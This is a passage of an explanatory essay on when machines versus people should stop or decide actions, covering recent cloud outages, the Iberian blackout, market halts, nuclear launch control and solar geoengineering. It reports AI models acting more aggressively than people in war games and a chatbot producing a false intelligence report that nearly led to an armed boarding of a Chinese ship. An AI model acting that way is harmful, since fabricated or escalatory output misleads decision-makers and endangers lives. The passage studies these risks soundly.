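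On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike caused a wider failure with a file that listed suspicious behaviour for its software to detect. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file referred to a 21st item of data, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software had never needed to read it. An automatic checker passed the new file because it too was designed for 21 items. When the software tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed.

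Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. A copy of CrowdStrike's notice on OEMDrivers dates the faulty file to 04:09 UTC and the corrected one to 05:27, so the company took 78 minutes to replace it. But many computers kept crashing before they could download the correction, and people had to repair them one at a time.

A person reviewing the file beforehand would probably have approved it because it had passed its checks, but if they had tried it on a few ordinary computers, they would have seen them crash.

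### Faults that automation could not repair

The failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to much of the internet, began without a human command. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how software updates the addresses of one of AWS's main databases. One program writes plans listing the machines to use, and three copies of a second program apply them. Shortly before midnight on 19 October 2025, one copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a new plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan because it was out of date. This left the database with no addresses in northern Virginia, one of AWS's most important regions, and none of the three copies could apply a new plan.

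Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. The recovery then caused a second failure. A system that manages physical servers tried to reconnect to all of them, but there were so many that its attempts expired before it could finish, and it queued new ones. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies before limiting the incoming work and restarting selected machines, which cleared the queue by 5:28 a.m.

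Automatic health checks caused a third problem. They tested new machines whose network settings had not fully arrived, marked some working equipment as faulty and took it out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the equipment came back into use.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure a month later. It uses a machine-learning model to tell people from bots, and every five minutes a program regenerates the file of traits the model uses. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicates in some of these files. The software normally used about 60 traits and had a limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). The faulty files exceeded that limit, and the software crashed on machines around the world.

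At first only some of the files were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page, which other companies host, happened to fail as well. An automated test detected the trouble within three minutes of the first errors, but people took almost three hours to identify the file and stop its spread. They replaced it with an old one and restarted the software.

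### Sending an update to a few computers first

In a *staged release*, a company sends an update to a small group of computers, waits to see whether anything goes wrong, then sends it to larger groups. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent their files everywhere almost at once, so the correlation between failures, in the terms of the hospital example, was close to 1.

Suppose a company sends each update to 1 percent of its customers' computers, then to 10 percent in total, and then to all of them. If monitoring catches 90 percent of the remaining faulty updates at each of the first two stages, the average share of computers that a faulty update reaches is

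$$0.9(0.01)+0.09(0.1)+0.01(1)=0.028,$$

or 2.8 percent, compared with 100 percent if the company releases it everywhere at once.

Waiting an hour after each of the first two stages delays the update by 1.9 hours for the average computer. If one update in 10,000 is faulty, staging is worthwhile unless an hour without the update does more than about a twenty-thousandth of the harm of a crash. An hour without a routine improvement does far less harm than that, but an hour without an urgent defence against an attack may do more.

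On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a widely used programming tool, and made a change that took effect worldwide within seconds. It broke 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2026). The company already released software in stages but had exempted changes to settings because it valued speed.

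By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged release to most internal settings changes. Software monitors each stage and automatically reverses harmful changes. For one of its services, Cloudflare updates free customers first and its most critical customers more slowly, so free customers bear more of the risk. CrowdStrike also adopted staged release, with a waiting period after each stage, and gave customers some control over when their computers receive updates.

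Staging catches only faults that appear during the wait. CrowdStrike's miscount had been in its software since February 2024 but did no harm until July, when a file used the 21st item. A staged release of the February software would have shown no problem, while staging the July file would have revealed the fault almost immediately.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a failure that occurred during Cloudflare's safety programme. Engineers considered it risky to remove customers' internet addresses manually, so they wrote a program to do it. The program was supposed to retrieve only the blocks of addresses awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank, so the database returned every block and the program began deleting them all.

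The program worked through the list gradually, which gave people time to notice. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks had gone offline. At that pace, the rest would have gone offline in about two and a half hours. Cloudflare now plans an automatic "circuit breaker" that stops changes that are too fast or too broad, since a person might not notice the next such program in time.

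### Relays and the Iberian blackout

Power grids have long depended on automatic disconnection. A protective relay measures the current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker if the reading passes a limit. On high-voltage lines, this typically cuts off a short circuit in about a tenth of a second. No person could approve that in time, so engineers choose the limits beforehand. A power plant that disconnects to protect its own equipment also stops supporting the rest of the grid.

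On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the grid had begun to oscillate half an hour earlier, with swings from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators responded by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines in southern Spain. Another standard measure, according to the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025), is to fix the flow on a direct-current link with France. Red Eléctrica had agreed this procedure with its French counterpart and says the procedure had damped oscillations very effectively for years.

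These measures calmed the oscillations but also helped to raise the voltage, because lightly loaded power lines tend to push it up. At 12:32 the voltage surged and power plants began to disconnect. Many had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Digital Substation, a trade site, puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29, less than ninety seconds after the surge began.

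The official inquiry brought together 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. They concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout, including gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators, according to a summary by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. Some protective equipment tripped too early. Automatic disconnection of customers, the usual last resort when generation is lost, came too late to stop the collapse.

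Operators were also too slow to connect shunt reactors, which are coils that lower the grid's voltage. A machine should have been connecting them. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) notes that operators switched the reactors by hand and needed time to decide. Enlit World reports that substantial reactor capacity was available as the voltage rose, but nobody activated it. According to EPRI, an American electricity research institute, automatic switching of such devices is not widespread in Spain.

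So Spain had automated the disconnection of generators, which made matters worse, but relied on people for the action that might have helped. Better generator settings and automatic reactors would have been more likely to work than putting an operator in charge of each generator's disconnection. That would not have solved the problem, because equipment can be damaged before a person can respond.

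Operators and regulators could have addressed poor voltage control in the months before the blackout, when they did not have to act in seconds. EPRI found that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits and that generators and customers had often been cut off as a result. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the inquiry's finding that ineffective voltage control was the key problem. Some commentators blamed a lack of inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed, but the inquiry found that even much more inertia would not have kept the system synchronised.

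Restoring Spain's transmission grid took until about four the next morning. Most power plants need electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that can start without it and with power from neighbouring countries. They then reconnect lines and customers in steps, because adding too much demand at once can bring the grid down again.

### Buying time in markets

Stock exchanges automatically pause trading when prices fall sharply, to give people time to think. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7 percent from the previous day's close. A 13 percent fall causes a second pause, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Regulators introduced such halts after the crash of October 1987. A 7 percent fall paused trading on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

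A much shorter pause can also work. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. An automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. Almost no one can reconsider an investment in five seconds, so the pause probably helped by interrupting a chain of automatic orders and giving buyers' orders time to arrive.

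China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause when a major share index moved 5 percent and a halt for the rest of the day at 7 percent. The two limits were close together, so investors who saw prices approaching one had a reason to sell before trading stopped. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening.

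### Who stops and who restarts

In many of these networks, people can set limits in advance, machines can stop an activity as soon as it exceeds one, and people can then decide how to restart it. The AI researcher Eric Drexler draws a related distinction between tactical decisions, which often need speed, and strategic ones, which can usually wait. Four of the computing failures show why speed matters more for stopping than for restarting.

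| Failure | Time until people stopped the fault or repaired it | Time until service was back |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 1 hour 18 minutes | 99 percent of computers within 11 days |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 2 hours 56 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 50 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |

Even skilled engineers needed most of an hour or longer to stop faults, some of which a machine could have stopped in seconds. Recovery took much longer, so letting people take a few minutes to decide how to restart would have added little delay. Their judgement could also prevent a second failure. Facebook's engineers, for example, restored services gradually because a sudden return of traffic and power demand might have caused new crashes.

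The rule fails for satellites because they cannot stop. A satellite that switches off its engine keeps moving at about 7.5 kilometres a second and may hit something. The machine has to choose an action, and people can contribute mainly by setting the threshold, agreeing who moves and supplying good data.

Stopping can also be dangerous when many parts of a network do it together. Facebook's servers, AWS's health checks and Spain's generators all followed rules that make sense for one faulty component but did harm when a shared problem made many components stop at once. Engineers can reduce this danger by limiting how much a machine may shut down without a person's agreement. AWS is adding such a limit on how much equipment its health checks can remove.

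A limit also needs a sensible response when something exceeds it. Cloudflare's limit of 200 traits was reasonable, at more than three times what it normally used, but letting the software crash when a file exceeded it was a mistake. Cloudflare has since changed the software to reject an unreadable file and keep using the old one. If there is no old file, the software lets traffic through without the bot check. For some other products, it blocks traffic instead, because letting it through unchecked would be worse. People make that choice for each product in advance, when they have time to compare the two kinds of error.

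People also don't have to decide every restart. American exchanges reopen after a 15-minute halt without anyone declaring the market safe, and Cloudflare's software can return to an earlier version by itself. Automatic recovery works well when engineers know which state is safe and have tested how to return to it. AWS needed its engineers in October 2025 because its server-management system had entered a state for which nobody had written a recovery procedure. AWS is now building tests of that recovery, so people may have less to do next time.

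The people who handle the remaining restarts need practice, and they need repair tools they can reach when the network is down. Facebook had rehearsed the loss of whole regions, which helped its engineers restore services safely, but it had never rehearsed losing the entire network between its data centres. Cloudflare used its own products to control access to its repair tools, so a failure of its network could lock out the staff who had to fix it. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 key services, and in April 2026 more than 200 of its staff practised using that access.

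## What has human control of nuclear weapons cost and prevented?

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. For about 80 years, governments with nuclear weapons have kept people in the decision to launch, and have accepted slower and less certain retaliation as a result. This is the longest-running case of giving up performance for human judgement.

### Always and never

Governments require that a nuclear weapon always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because many devices that serve one requirement weaken the other. A coded lock stops a thief, but it also stops an officer who has a genuine order but never received the code. In the terms used earlier, a failure of "always" is a miss and a failure of "never" is a wrongful action.

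The disadvantages of human control depend on how long people have to decide. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Under a policy of *launch on warning*, a country fires its missiles before the incoming ones can destroy them. This may leave leaders only minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, while in other situations they would have days or weeks. A government with submarines hidden at sea can wait to see whether anything explodes and still retaliate, so it loses much less by giving people time to decide.

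A failure to retaliate is also an unusual kind of miss, because retaliation is valuable mainly as a deterrent and can't bring back anyone killed in the first strike. In the loss inequality, an officer who might refuse a genuine order does harm mostly by making an attack more likely, an effect nobody can measure. No nuclear attack has occurred since 1945, so human control has required staff and money and made retaliation somewhat less certain, but has not yet caused a miss.

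### Two keys and a code

Under the *two-person rule*, the two officers in an American Minuteman missile's underground launch capsule must turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Five such capsules control a squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch normally needs votes from two of them. A single capsule can also launch the missiles, in case the others have been destroyed, but its vote takes effect only after a delay, during which any surviving capsule can cancel it.

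Suppose, with invented numbers, that each officer has a 95 percent chance of turning the key on a genuine order and a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to turn it without one. Requiring two officers cuts the chance of an unauthorised launch to one in a million, but the pair fails to carry out nearly one genuine order in ten. If there are five pairs on duty, ten officers in all, and a launch requires any two pairs, a genuine order would be carried out 99.96 percent of the time and the chance of an unauthorised launch would be about 1 in 100 billion.

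These figures assume that the officers err independently. But a president who believed a false warning could send the same launch order to every capsule, and every crew would be right to think it genuine. The two-person rule therefore does almost nothing to guard against a president's mistake, though it protects well against a rogue officer.

Coded locks have the same limitation. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with little more than a lone sentry to prevent their use. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks, called *permissive action links*, for the weapons in Europe. Some commanders cared more that the weapons would always fire when ordered. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the codes on its missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that they would not slow a launch. The Air Force denies this.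 American submarine crews could fire without a code from outside until the 1990s, and British crews still can, because an enemy might kill whoever was supposed to send the code.

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement. Officers confirm that the order comes from the president, but they have no say in whether it is wise. In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, a group of Nobel laureates has called for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. That would extend the two-person rule to the one decision it doesn't cover, but it would slow the decision somewhat.

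### The officer in the Perimeter bunker

The Soviet Union worried that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s it deployed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

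Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, later explained that in the last step, the officers in the bunker would fire special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. He said the Soviet military had considered a version without any officers and rejected it.

Perimeter was therefore only partly automated. Machines gathered and analysed the information, leaders decided in advance when to switch the system on, and people carried out the launch. Less is known about how free those people were to refuse. They may have had orders to launch whenever the conditions were met. Even if they could refuse, an officer sealed underground with dead phone lines would have had little evidence to base that decision on.

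Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he was killed. This is a good argument, because using automation to retaliate gives people more time to assess a warning. Britain gets a similar benefit without automation. Each prime minister writes a letter, kept in a safe on every missile submarine, with instructions for the captain if the government has been destroyed.

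### Four warnings of attacks that were not happening

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert after about six minutes. Someone had mistakenly entered a training scenario into the live warning computers, which engineers had built in a way that allowed the error. The military later set up a separate site for testing.

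On 3 June 1980, screens at the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska showed two incoming missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. The warning computers constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. Officers became suspicious because different command posts were seeing different numbers and the sensors showed nothing. A standard error check that banks and phone companies already used would have rejected the messages before anyone saw them.

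The warning that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in September 1983 was also a machine error. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile flames. Petrov doubted the warning because the radar operators had reported nothing and because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, its stages separating much like those of an American submarine missile. It was a research rocket, launched to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but officials had not told the radar crews. President Yeltsin opened the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. The radar crews kept tracking the rocket until they saw it was heading away from Russia. Their equipment had worked properly throughout, and the error was human. Some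 specialists doubt that Yeltsin was close to ordering anything.

Machines caused two of the four alarms and people caused the other two. People stopped all four from going further, mostly by checking other sensors, which a computer can also do. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence for having independent sensors than for having a person read them.

Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles is harder to automate because it depends on understanding what an attacker would want. The same is true of judging how likely an attack is before any alarm sounds. When a danger is rare, most alarms are false, so an alarm during a calm period is almost certainly false, but the same alarm during a severe crisis may well be genuine. An engineer can program a machine for either situation, but someone has to decide which one applies.

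People can also misjudge the risk of attack. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that the Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to a war scare during a NATO exercise in November 1983, weeks after Petrov's alarm.

### What the survivors can prove

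No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, but this record is weaker evidence for human control than it seems. A Senate report found that in the 18 months to June 1980, American officers had to evaluate about 150 alarms as possible threats. Handling 150 alarms without a mistaken launch barely rules out a failure rate of 2 percent per alarm, which would be intolerable. Most of these alarms were also easy to dismiss, so they are even weaker evidence of how officers would handle a convincing one.

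There is also a selection effect in this record. If an alarm in 1979 had started a nuclear war, far fewer people would be alive to study false alarms. People studying them now would therefore tend to find that none had led to nuclear war, whether human judgement was excellent or the world was lucky. This affects the details of the incidents less than the count of wars, since the details show what officers looked at and how long they took.

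With conventional weapons, people under pressure have failed to catch mistakes, both by rejecting correct computer data and by accepting incorrect data. In July 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery's computer classified a British jet as an enemy missile. The operators trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

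Human control has probably prevented some launches that a fully automatic system relying on a single source of data would have made. Nobody has built such a system for nuclear weapons, so this comparison is hypothetical. A better-designed system that compared several sensors would have rejected at least the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

The main argument for automation is that retaliation has to be certain, so that an enemy gains nothing from killing the president first. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that fast and stealthy new missiles leave so little time to respond that the United States may need its own automated system, like Dead Hand.

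Automation might also make threats more believable. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would be suicidal. A computer doesn't take that into account unless it is programmed to. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

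Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and members of Parliament. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. They first read that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to answer with at least one nuclear weapon. In some cases Putin would decide whether to launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. Participants learned that Western intelligence had confirmed the threat was real.

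| Participants | Perceived chance of a nuclear strike if NATO acts | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived chance of an accidental strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
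| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The second group and the members of Parliament read milder wording, which left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Each member of Parliament considered both kinds of threat.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, now give the effect on the public's belief as over 13 points, and call the effects meaningful but modest. Automation made members of Parliament less willing to defy Russia, even though it didn't make them think a strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. The members may also have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

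A real government would find the threat harder to make, because its enemy would have reason to doubt that the system was switched on. Any government would have a reason to bluff, and it would be unlikely to hand over the source code as proof. The Soviet Union didn't announce Perimeter, so the system could do little to deter anyone. In the first experiment, replacing the vague warning with an explicit threat was also enough to raise the share of people who thought a strike likely from 35 percent to 56 percent.

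Any advantage from automating nuclear retaliation goes to the country making the threat, while everyone bears the added risk of an accident. If two opposing countries both automate, neither can back down. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose such systems for this reason. They recommend that nuclear states protect their ability to retaliate after an attack, which makes automation less tempting.

### Frightened people and untested machines

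The other argument for automation is that people judge badly in a nuclear crisis. Deterrence theory assumes that leaders calmly weigh gains and losses. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) cites decades of research showing that mental shortcuts, biases and emotion distort people's choices, even about war. The psychologist Paul Slovic is known for his work on *psychic numbing*, in which people's concern does not grow with the number of lives at risk. A president choosing between options that would kill 10 million and 20 million people may barely feel the difference.

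Some wargames support this worry. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series in which military officers, officials and academics played through a crisis, and some groups could hack the other side's nuclear command. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of those groups launched a nuclear attack. The wargames also count against automation, because hackers have more to gain from a system with no person in it.

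Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could start one by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding decision-makers with information. Their warning is about combining people with AI, so full automation would in principle avoid some of these risks. But a machine would need to make the decision better than a frightened person would, and nobody knows how to show that it does.

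In Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), military analyst Paul Scharre points out that self-driving cars still crash on highways despite abundant data on highway driving, and asks what data anyone has for nuclear war. Experts interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discuss why AI systems are more trigger-happy than people in war games, but simulations are a poor substitute for real data because a language model may treat a game differently from a war.

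Scharre's objection applies much more to deciding whether to launch than to detecting missiles, since militaries have recorded thousands of test launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to remove false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or notice that a sensor was faulty. Such tools might have prevented the alarms of 1980 and 1983. They would not have helped in 1995, when the radar had detected a real rocket and the crews needed to know why Norway had launched it.

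Agahi concludes that AI should support human judgement without replacing it. Peters (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, reaches a similar view in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. He wants the American military to use language models to study how conflicts escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launches probably outweigh the benefits.

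Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority, apart from some work such as cybersecurity for nuclear command systems. It is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. An automated launch is therefore not the most immediate danger in the United States. Intelligence analysis can also lead to a war, and it already uses AI.

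### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and prepared to seize the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

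ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises what CNN learned. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials decided to look more closely at the report. They discovered the mistake and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

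CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Boarding the ship would have been an armed confrontation between two nuclear powers over an invented cargo, though it would not necessarily have led to fighting, let alone to the use of nuclear weapons.

People were involved at every step, from the analyst who chose to use the chatbot to the readers who passed on the report and the commanders who ordered the operation. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, contrasts this with Petrov's alarm and sees it as a textbook case of automation bias. That fits the analyst, but the commanders don't seem to have known at first that a machine was involved. Petrov knew his warning came from a computer and could ask the radar operators for independent evidence, whereas the commanders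 had a document that looked like the reliable ones they had read before.

Adding more people at the end of such a chain would not have helped much, because ten commanders who read the same false report still have only one piece of evidence. The people who stopped the operation succeeded because they asked where the claim had originally come from. A president facing incoming missiles would have only minutes to do this, not the hours or days they had.

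Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question their sources. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. By her account, the error was an old one that AI made more persuasive. A partly traditional remedy could be for reports to state which conclusions a model had drawn and link each to the original evidence.

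The ship is another example subject to survivorship bias, since people caught the error. On the first day of the same war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data was the likely cause, and that questions remain about the role of an AI targeting system in the strike. The company behind that system has since changed it to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

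### Subordinates who can refuse

The danger can also come from the people in charge, rather than from false information reaching them, and then the last safeguard is a subordinate who refuses. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. According to later accounts from the crew, the exhausted captain wanted to prepare a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it.

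*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains what armies would lose by replacing such people with machines. Soldiers must generally obey, but they have a little room for judgement. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. A perfectly obedient machine does none of this, so if machines replace every layer of command, whoever or whatever controls the top controls the whole force, whether that is a hacker, a coup leader or a faulty AI system.

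People in a chain of command can stop many illegal orders even if each of them rarely refuses. If an illegal order had to pass through 20 people, and each had a 5 percent chance of stopping it, it would get through only 36 percent of the time. But if each also had a 1 percent chance of stopping a proper order, together they would block 18 percent of proper orders. This is the always/never dilemma again, and it explains why armed forces train so hard for obedience. The US Air Force discharged Harold Hering, an officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

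Torges divides the safeguards nuclear states have developed into three types and proposes using them for military AI. *Integrity of command* means that a force acts only on genuine orders, which is the purpose of coded locks. *Containment* limits how many weapons any one person or system can control. *Soundness of command* means checking whether the order itself is acceptable by requiring a second person's agreement or allowing subordinates to refuse.

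Torges argues that commanders have good reasons to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control from outsiders, but that soundness limits the commanders themselves and usually needs their agreement. The history of American nuclear weapons supports this argument. Presidents accepted locks and two-person crews for everyone below them but kept sole authority for themselves.

A machine could also refuse orders if its designers gave it narrow criteria such as legality, and it would not fear a court martial. But thousands of copies of one system would all accept or all refuse the same order, so an attacker would need only one argument or flaw that worked. Twenty officers differ in what they know and what they will tolerate. This inconsistency makes people worse at pricing insurance, but it is part of their value as a safeguard.

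### What governments have promised

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". As of July 2026, President Trump was not known to have withdrawn the American commitment, according to Lawfare. Scharre and Depp call the statement a valuable first step but say much work remains.

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists similar promises from Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The promises vary in scope. The American defence act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" such decisions, which is broader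 because it also covers the information a president receives.

The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what a human in the loop must be able to do. The definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012 requires a person to select specific targets and authorise the attack. Perimeter would arguably satisfy the American law, since an officer had to act before anything was launched. A decision based on a false report like the one about the Chinese ship would satisfy the statement by Biden and Xi, because a person would have made it.

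In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to go further by adopting *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as well as of the final decision. It passed with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no state with nuclear weapons supported it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind governments.

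Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding treaty against automated launches, but admit that checking compliance would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. Inspectors can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether a computer or an officer would fire them. They think a formal promise would still make the consequences of automating launches more serious, especially if governments also wrote it into their own laws.

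Governments can also inspect their own systems without needing an agreement with an enemy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a report on AI and nuclear security. According to NTI (2025), one concern in some of the interviews was that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient when technology makes the available information less reliable. In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent reviews of how its weapons might be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority.

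Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaved largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. NTI warns that AI may not meet either assumption. It wants reviewers to find out where AI already influences warnings, intelligence and advice, including in systems that people don't think of as nuclear. The analyst's chatbot would have been easy to overlook because it wasn't part of a weapons system.

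## Who should decide if the climate could be steered?

A leader who receives a missile warning may have minutes to decide. Governments that wanted to cool the planet would need years to prepare and decades to carry it out, so people could take part at every stage. The decision would still be difficult because everyone would live with the result and countries would want different ones.

The best-known method is *stratospheric aerosol injection*, a form of solar geoengineering (reflecting a little sunlight back into space). Aircraft would release sulfur dioxide or another substance about 20 kilometres up, where it would form a thin haze. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally, and The Debrief reports that one cooled the planet by about 0.5 degrees Celsius for nearly two years. The haze settles out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replenishing it, and the greenhouse gases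 would stay in the air throughout.

Optimistic estimates put the cost at about \$10 billion a year for each degree of cooling, but a study led by Columbia University, described in The Debrief, found that success depends as much on governance as on physics.

### Research, companies and rules in 2026

Kushnir (2026) points out in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that the world has not decided whether to use the technology. Most research still takes place in computer models, but the start-up Stardust has raised \$75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers, according to Young (2026) in *Stardust has raised \$75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*. Three people affiliated with the company co-wrote *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), so the company is also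 producing some of the evidence about the safety of what it hopes to sell. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders.

*Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found no international framework for governing it. Members of the UN biodiversity convention agreed in 2010 to hold off on large-scale geoengineering until the science was adequate, but the agreement isn't binding and the United States never joined the convention. Tennessee and Florida have banned the practice within their borders, but the bans would not stop aircraft elsewhere from dimming the sun over either state.

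### A thermostat with three settings

Engineers have worked out in some detail how a machine could run such a programme. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, gave a controller three temperature targets in a climate model. If $\psi$ is latitude and angle brackets mean an average over the Earth's surface, the three quantities are

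$$T_0=\langle T\rangle,\qquad T_1=\langle T\sin\psi\rangle,\qquad T_2=\left\langle T\,\tfrac{1}{2}(3\sin^2\psi-1)\right\rangle.$$

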